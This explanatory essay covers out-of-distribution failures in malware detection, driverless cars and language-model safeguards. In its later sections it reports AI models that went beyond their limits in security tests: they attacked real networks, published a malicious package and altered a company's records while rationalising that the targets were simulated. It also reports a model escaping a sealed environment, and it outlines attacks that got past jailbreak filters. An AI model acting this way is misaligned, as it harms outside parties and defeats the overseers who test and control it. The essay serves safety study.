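Each stage of the loop takes time. If engineers retrain once a month, a malware family that appears just after one update can spread for weeks before the next, even if an analyst labels it on the first day. Teams that rely on antivirus verdicts face a longer delay, because Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that verdicts take about a year to settle. Some programs that look harmless at first are later reclassified as malware, so retraining on early verdicts teaches the classifier that some malware is safe. Waiting for the verdicts to settle avoids many of these errors but means training on samples that are about a year old.

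One way to avoid the delay is to let the classifier label new samples itself. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, uses a group of models that retrain on the labels they jointly assign. When Barbero and colleagues tested it over two years, its performance was mediocre but fairly steady until the last four months. It then deteriorated, even though nobody was trying to mislead it, because wrong labels had made the models worse and the worse models produced more wrong labels.

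An attacker could cause similar damage deliberately, since anyone can submit an app to a store or a file to a scanning service. If mislabeled samples enter the training data, the next version of the classifier may accept programs that the current one would catch. Human review protects the labels, but an attacker can waste analysts' time by filling the quarantine with harmless but strange files. CADE ranks flagged samples by their distance from the nearest known family, so the strangest decoys would go to the top of the list and analysts would reach real threats later.

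The loop can also miss malware even without tampering. If analysts see only samples that the system flags as uncertain or unfamiliar, they never see malware that it confidently accepts as harmless. They learn about such programs from victims or other security companies. Checking a few accepted programs at random would help. If one in 50 accepted programs were malicious, ten random checks a day would find one about every five days.

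## Driverless cars in conditions they were not prepared for

A malware filter can hold a doubtful file in quarantine until an analyst has time to look at it. A driverless car at 45 mph has only seconds to deal with something unfamiliar, and stopping can itself be dangerous. Hodge and colleagues divide the conditions that can find such a car unprepared into three regions, and give an example of each for a system that reads traffic signs:

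- Outside the operational design domain: a Chinese sign, for a car developed for the European market
- Inside the domain but thinly covered by data: a rare sign that appears in only a few training images, so the model may not learn it
- Covered by data but wrongly learned: a sign that the model fails to learn because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is most likely to catch the Chinese sign and may catch the rare one. It may well miss the wrongly learned sign, which looks like the training data. Hodge and colleagues still count that sign as OOD with respect to the model, a broader use of the term than in most benchmarks. They also point out that safety claims hold only inside the operational design domain, so engineers need a way to tell when a car has left it. If a car could drive anywhere, its domain would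 be the whole world, and every surprise would be a gap in the data or the learning.

These regions describe what a car fails to recognise, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on what happens next. Some cars recognise a hazard and respond badly to it, while others request human help and wait in traffic because nobody is free to answer. Recent accidents and recalls include failures of recognition, response and human support, and a better detector would address only some of them.

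### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

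The car was well inside its operational design domain. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, the car was within Uber's 45 mph limit, and Uber's test cars had driven the same mapped route about 50,000 times. Uber's restrictions ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The table shows how the software classified her and predicted her path.

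| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
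| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so after each change the software treated the woman as a new object that did not seem to be moving. When a classification lasted long enough for a prediction, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could have predicted that a pedestrian would cross between junctions, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

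The software labeled unknown objects "other", so it already had a version of the "neither" class that a cat-and-dog classifier lacks. It used this label several times, but this didn't help because the software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. An OOD detector that produced the same label more reliably would have led to the same response. The rapid changes of class were also a warning, and an engineer could have programmed the car to slow down for any object whose class changed several times in a second, even if the software couldn't identify it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes.

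For part of this time, the car had enough room to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and let the deceleration increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, and about 22 metres from it at 1.2 seconds, when the software recognised an emergency.

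The software then delayed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 of those 22 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator. By the end of the delay, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the impact, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

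Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so these results are somewhat optimistic, but they still suggest that a much simpler second system could have prevented the death or made it less likely.

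That left the operator as the fallback. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. People find it hard to stay attentive when a system nearly always works, a problem the NTSB calls automation complacency.

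### When a whole fleet needs help at once

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars can send requests to remote staff. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo described what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

Waymo had correctly programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back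 to its depots in waves.

The failure was mainly a lack of capacity, which can arise when many cars need help at once. CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities* put the company's Bay Area fleet at about 1,000 cars. Suppose each car independently has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment. On average ten cars need help, with a standard deviation of about three, so 25 staff, each helping one car at a time, are nearly always enough. Now suppose a power cut raises the chance to 10% for every car at the same time. About 100 cars need help, and 75 have to wait. Some will block other cars, which may then need help too. Covering such a day would take four times as many staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

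An OOD detector that alerts a person would have the same weakness, because many alarms could arrive at once. Cars in one city run the same software, so a condition unfamiliar to one is likely to be unfamiliar to all. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector classifies individual inputs, not how many alarms will arrive together. A more sensitive threshold would make the backlog worse, as would an attacker who deliberately caused false alarms.

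Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, criticised the fallback itself. Engineers call the state a car should reach when it can't carry on a "minimal risk condition", and Smith wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. The standard also sorts cars by level of automation. A level 4 car must reach safety without a human driver, while a level 3 car may rely on one to take over. Smith thinks a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3.

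Smith also offered explanations that he labelled speculation. The outage might have cut wireless links, leaving the cars without help. The cars' software might have rejected the remote staff's suggestions. Or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests once they exceeded capacity, which can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this last explanation, but it also fits a simple staff shortage. Pictures showed some cars blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

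Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This cuts the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are unusually chaotic, so it is an improvement only if the cars make good decisions on their own in those conditions. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which is some evidence that they do, but Waymo did not publish how often a person had stepped in.

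### Detecting a hazard and driving on

Car makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's reports describe two problems in which its cars detected something important but responded incorrectly.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo said the defect was that a car on a higher-speed road may slow for flood water but not stop.

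Detecting water is easier than judging whether a car can cross it, and the word "potentially" suggests that the software was unsure. Even then, the right response may be to stop. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, H the harm from entering deep water and c the harm from stopping for no reason. Stopping is better when pH is greater than c, or

p > c/H.

If entering deep water does 500 times as much harm as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep exceeds 0.2%. A needless stop does more harm on a fast road, because another driver may run into the back of the stopped car. This might explain why Waymo's cars slowed on such roads instead of stopping, though the company gave no reason. A car that can estimate the probability well will still respond badly if engineers have misjudged how harmful either outcome is.

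The other problem concerned school buses. Drivers must wait while a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, or began to, but in some circumstances drove on before the lights were off or the arm was in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. Waymo had already updated the affected cars by then. The cars had evidently reacted to the bus, so at least part of the failure was in how they responded. The update may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed the update.

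### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars started driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of 13 cases.

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

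Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) noted that this was the company's second recall in just over a month. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also slowed a car when it detected that the car might be in one. This is a sensible response to doubt because slowing down a little is much less disruptive than an emergency stop. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance when a car entered a zone. The company began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and by June 29 all its driverless cars had the new software.

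The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, lists eight closed-lane incidents from the recall documents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the same documents and adds that Waymo had updated the software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. In the three incidents after that update, cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones.

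Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on November 5. If this is the same event and that date is correct, it happened before the update and is not evidence against it. If the correct date is November 9, the update failed within days. November 9 has better support because two reports based on the recall documents give that date, but there may have been two separate incidents with three cars each.

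On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited the repeated entries into construction zones and an attempt by a Waymo car on Highway 280 to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. This was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

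Waymo filed a recall for the closed-lane problem on November 19. Rivers reports that it covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. The June recall of 3,871 vehicles included only cars with the older, fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways. As of late November, Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways while it worked on a remedy.

A separate recall on the same day dealt with police hand signals. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. If the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the error would resemble the lost tracking history in Tempe, but the description is too short to tell. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this problem on November 6.

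### What failed in each case

The table sorts the main events by what went wrong. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle the matter.

| Event | Recognition | Response | Capacity to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, March 2018 | Never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Treated unknown objects as stationary and delayed braking | Operator was looking away |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Worked | Right rule, but some cars waited in traffic | Too many requests at once |
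| School buses, recall of December 2025 | Worked at first | Drove on too early | Not a reported factor |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected the water | Slowed but did not stop | Not a reported factor |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Missed the closure signs | Unclear | Not a reported factor |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear, may have put other hazards first | Not a reported factor |
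| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Failed, at least in part | Failed to avoid the lanes | Not a reported factor |

Waymo's recall filings describe what its cars did and, in general terms, why, but not whether the cars use an OOD detector. A car might have had an excellent detector whose alarm other software overrode, or it might have had no detector. The events are therefore evidence about how hard the task is, but not evidence for or against any particular detection method.

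Most of these hazards were already known. Smith calls the conditions in the blackout unusual but foreseeable, and Waymo had written a rule for dark signals. Floods, school buses and roadworks are also familiar to car designers, and Waymo's developers almost certainly had plenty of pictures of traffic cones. A closed lane may be difficult because of how ordinary objects are arranged, since a row of cones between two lanes means something different from a row on the hard shoulder. A detector built to flag unfamiliar objects could rate such a scene as normal, much as photographs of several familiar things together passed as normal under some scores in the BROAD benchmark.

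In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, safety researcher Philip Koopman says construction zones are the third problem, after flooded roads and school buses, for which Waymo tried a quick fix, had further incidents and ended up with a recall. He argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating after the first construction-zone entry on April 11, without waiting for more a week later. Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in testing and refining its technology. The filings do not show how thoroughly the company investigated each event, so they are compatible with both accounts. But a repair for missed ramp signs in Phoenix would not necessarily help with cones in California, just as success on one benchmark is weak evidence of success on another.

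A regulator can't tell from the number of incidents alone whether the June software helped. The filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and the later reports list 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The totals are similar, but Waymo had more cars by the fall, and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The regulator would also need to know how many closed lanes the cars came across in each period and how many they avoided.

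### Restricting where cars drive

When engineers can't quickly make a car handle a condition, they can keep the car away from it. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The freeway ban is a much broader version of the same remedy. In terms of Hodge and colleagues' regions, both measures shrink the operational design domain so that the data and the model cover more of what remains.

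Limiting a driverless car to a defined set of places and conditions, called its domain, has advantages. A car that stays in the depot during a storm doesn't have to judge the depth of water, and an inspector can check a map more easily than a neural network. In California the domain is also a legal limit, because the Department of Motor Vehicles has to approve it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the department approved an expanded domain for the company on November 21, 2025. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the freeway restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Paoletto reports that the company must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

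Restrictions on where a car may drive work best when the operator learns of a hazard before the car reaches it. Forecasts give warning of floods, and road authorities publish planned closures. But a power cut can come without warning, and a crew may put out cones within minutes of a crash. In those cases, the operator can either keep its cars off a whole class of road or rely on the car to detect the problem. When a restriction is sudden, the operator also has to deal with cars already on the road. During the blackout, Waymo needed to get its fleet off streets that were already jammed. Restrictions also protect only against the conditions they name. The car in Tempe was restricted to mapped routes when driving autonomously, and it was on one of them when it killed someone.

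Keeping the cars off freeways could also do harm if people then travel with worse drivers. Rivers cites Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Claims Journal reports the company's more general claim that its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks. If the figure is even roughly right, it is a strong argument against banning the cars altogether.

Waymo's comparison of its serious crashes with those of human drivers is weaker evidence of safety around closed freeway lanes. The figure comes from the company, and the comparison depends on which crashes count as serious and whether the human drivers faced similar roads and weather. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so each new restriction removes some difficult miles from its record. An average over all trips also can't reveal a high risk in a rare situation. The incidents in this case may not appear in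 the figure, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash total. The traffic jams during the blackout could also have delayed an ambulance without being counted as crashes.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the danger is low. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, 11 in a row without one would still happen about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if the entries were not independent, and the three on November 9 may have had much in common. Road workers are at greatest risk and get no benefit from the ride. A temporary freeway restriction seems reasonable on this evidence, since for most passengers it only means a slower trip.

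If Waymo only restricted its cars, it would stop collecting examples of closed lanes and would never produce a car that can handle them. It therefore plans to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Uber relied on the same kind of fallback in Tempe, so the safety of this testing will depend on how well Waymo keeps its specialists alert.

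## Language models facing new attacks and unfamiliar surroundings

Engineers can list the roads and weather in which a driverless car may operate, but they can't list everything users may ask a general-purpose language model. It is also hard to say which inputs are out of distribution (OOD) for a model trained on much of the public internet. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out that nobody can define precisely what such a huge training collection left out, and *LUNA* (2023) notes that outsiders often can't inspect the collection at all. Researchers sometimes use text published after a certain date as OOD data, but these tests soon go out of date because newer models may have trained on that text. Recent text can also closely resemble older text, as a report of yesterday's football match would.

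*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) warns that unfamiliar inputs may do more harm to a language model's output than to an image classifier's single label, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. If each token had a 0.1% chance of going wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one error, even if earlier errors didn't make later ones more likely.

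### A narrower standard of comparison

Developers can avoid some of these problems by comparing inputs with something smaller than the whole internet. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treat the data used for fine-tuning as in-distribution. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a general model to a particular task. Their score compares the probabilities that the model gives a text after and before this training:

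score(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x).

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on customers' questions. A question about overdrafts might have a log-probability of −40 under the fine-tuned model and −60 under the original, and subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 20. A request for a poem might have −70 and −65, for a score of −5. The subtraction removes much of the advantage that short, simple texts have under any language model, which is similar to the advantage plain images had under Glow. The original model approximates the distribution of OOD inputs, the missing part of the ratio that Li and colleagues recommend. This works if OOD inputs resemble general internet text, but an attacker's input may not.

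For safety, it matters more whether a request resembles the data that developers used to train a safety filter, and whether the model's surroundings match the setting that developers assumed, such as a test with no internet access. A request that is ordinary for the language model may be unlike anything in the filter's training data.

### Testing filters on attacks they have not seen

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to get around its safeguards. Many services add a filter, a separate classifier that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Like malware, jailbreaks come in families that share a technique. Researchers test a filter on new families by leaving whole families out of its training data.

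Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, built filters from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). A language model used this list to generate examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers. The team varied the examples by translating and rephrasing them and by applying known jailbreak techniques, then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

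Anthropic recruited people to look for a universal jailbreak against a prototype safeguard, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks drew answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes its success much less impressive.

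An improved version was practical to use, though the recruits never attacked it. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the variations in its training data. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same language model without the filters. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. All the attempts sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test varied the form of attack much more than the subject, and a filter can do well by recognising the subject.

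Later testing found two classes of attack that got past this design, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. Both exploited the fact that one classifier saw only the request and the other only the answer. Anthropic had foreseen part of the problem in 2025 and trained the request classifier to block attempts to disguise answers, which shows that particular versions of a known threat can still succeed. The attacks also made the model less capable, but by varying amounts. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

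The new design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This took more computation, so the team added a lighter first stage that passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the language model already computes while writing. It therefore adds almost no computation, like the post-hoc detectors that reuse an image classifier's features. The table compares four systems. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

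| System | Relative cost of filtering | Attempts | Serious flaws | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The probe saves a lot of computation because, out of a million exchanges, it passes only about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, which combines its own score with the probe's. Of the million, 500 end in refusal. A false alarm in the first stage uses only some extra computing time, so engineers can make that stage very sensitive. As with the combined image detectors, the two stages make different kinds of mistakes, so they work better together than two similar classifiers would.

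The evidence for greater security is weaker. If the final system had the same rate of serious flaws as the separate classifiers, testers would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system has no clear advantage over the two-stage system without the probe. The test questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. The new design explains little of the drop in refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% in the final system, because their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

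Detection of unseen families was also high in other 2026 tests. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trained a defence on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. When trained on three families of harmful requests, it rejected 96.6%. The defence therefore seems to have learned what harmful requests have in common, whatever their form. It accepted 98.5% of harmless requests in one test but wrongly refused 10.3% in another, presumably because the second used harmless requests that look harmful.

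The defence in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) detects only attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. In tests that held out each of four attack families in turn, it detected 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. All four families of attack have the same goal, which probably makes an unseen one easier to recognise. Each test also included only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%. At a million requests a day, that would mean about 3,000 false alarms.

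Holding out a family may still leave the filter with clues about where the test prompts came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore trains a filter on every dataset except one and tests it on the one left out, so the filter can't learn that dataset's style. None of these designs tests what happens when an attacker adapts to the filter, a gap that also made many image detectors look safer than they were.

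### Learning from the first successful attack

Developers can also accept that some new attacks will succeed and try to react quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with six jailbreak strategies. They gave each defence one or more successful examples of a strategy and had a language model write 1,000 similar attacks. They then tested the defence on new attacks using the same strategy and on altered versions of it. They call the altered versions "out-of-distribution", although these belong to attack families the defence was given examples of.

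The best defence retrained the filter on the generated attacks. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks more than 240-fold and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. The average success rate across both groups was 1.3% when the team used all 1,000 generated attacks and about 12% when it used none. Another defence, which blocked text patterns found in the examples, also worked well on attacks like those it had seen. But it lost much more of its effectiveness on altered versions, as malware signatures usually do. Retraining increased refusals of harmless requests only slightly, partly because the filter had trained on requests from the same collection as the test.

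Companies now run the same loop of detection, labelling and retraining on deployed language models that analysts use on malware. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that starts from at least 30 examples of each new threat. It also tracks the filter's results on six general benchmarks, since learning to block one attack could make the filter worse at something else. The study compares the filter with AdaptiveGuard, which flags jailbreaks as OOD inputs and then trains on them.

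Attacks that testers miss can disrupt a model's deployment, as a case from June 2026 shows. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the model for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government apparently knew of a jailbreak that testers, in thousands of hours of work, had missed or at least not reported as universal. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

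The model was available again by July 1 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The threat went from unknown to known in less than three weeks, but customers had no access to the model in the meantime. The 99% figure applies to the technique Anthropic had seen and doesn't predict how well the classifier will block a new one.

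The harm done before a repair depends on how soon someone notices the attack and how much damage each answer does. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads online and people use it 200 times an hour. If the developer needs two days to notice it and another to retrain the filter, the model will have given 14,400 harmful answers by then. That may be tolerable if the answers contain swear words, but Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. They also assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards. If nobody recognises an attack, the developer has no example of it to train the filter on.

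An attacker who needs many answers gives the developer more time. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a complex process. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten answers is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A real attacker can retry, which improves the odds but also produces more requests for a monitor to notice. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which could help developers decide which jailbreaks justify an emergency response.

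### Real networks that models treated as part of an exercise

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had attacked real systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment had an open connection. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a wider search found a fourth. In September, Anthropic analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The table gives the assumption each model expressed in its written reasoning or in its answers to later questions.

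| Model | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it reached was simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | It was inside a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into an outside system, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was part of the exercise | Copied and altered the company's user records |
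| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Broke into an outside system after its attempts to quit failed |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the network was real. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the rest. At one point it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, and then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

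In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. This view had some support, since the prompts were false, security exercises often include realistic details, and the research model also found some signs that its surroundings were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

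The best support for the later view comes from replaying the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. Adding clearer signs of a real network just before the model committed to publishing the package raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the network was live stopped it from publishing the package by the original route. Replays are imperfect evidence because they start with a model already partway through an attack, but they suggest better recognition alone would not have prevented the harm.

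### Odd inputs and wrong assumptions

An OOD detector that checked each input separately might have flagged nothing, since login pages and lists of software packages are ordinary inputs for a language model. These inputs were alarming because they came from a network that was assumed not to exist. To detect this, a monitor has to compare what it observes with an assumption about the environment, so someone must first write that assumption down in a form the monitor can check.

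A model can also interpret evidence in a way that makes its assumption impossible to disprove. Suppose a model starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, and each observation it makes is twice as likely on the real internet. Ten independent observations multiply the odds that the network is real by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 50%. But if the model assumes that the designers could have copied every realistic detail, each observation is equally likely in both cases, and the odds never change. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way. When outside security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

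Mythos 5 should not have needed to be certain that the target was real before stopping. When Anthropic interrupted a replay to ask for the probability that it was real, the model answered 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was proceeding. By the rule for a car approaching flood water, even a 1% probability is enough reason to stop if continuing could do more than 100 times as much harm as stopping.

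Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays, adding evidence that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference to how often the model interacted with the company's system. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it did so from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Even a perfect detector of real networks would not have helped, because the model had already recognised that the company was real.

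The models also lacked a reliable way to quit. The research model's target shut down during its exercise, which made the task impossible. In replays where the instructions let the model quit without penalty if the environment failed, it always quit within four steps of discovering the problem. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

### Which checks belong outside the model

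Engineers can check directly whether a test environment is sealed, without needing a language model to weigh clues. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation and confirm that the task is solvable. The isolation check must cover every machine in the exercise, since the research model reached the internet through its target machines.

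Checking that a network is sealed before a test starts can't catch a connection that opens later. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic therefore also asks for continuous monitoring of network activity, and for its own tests it has built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs and alerts a person. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Checking for a sealed network would have been pointless there, so safety depended on limiting what the model could do with its access.

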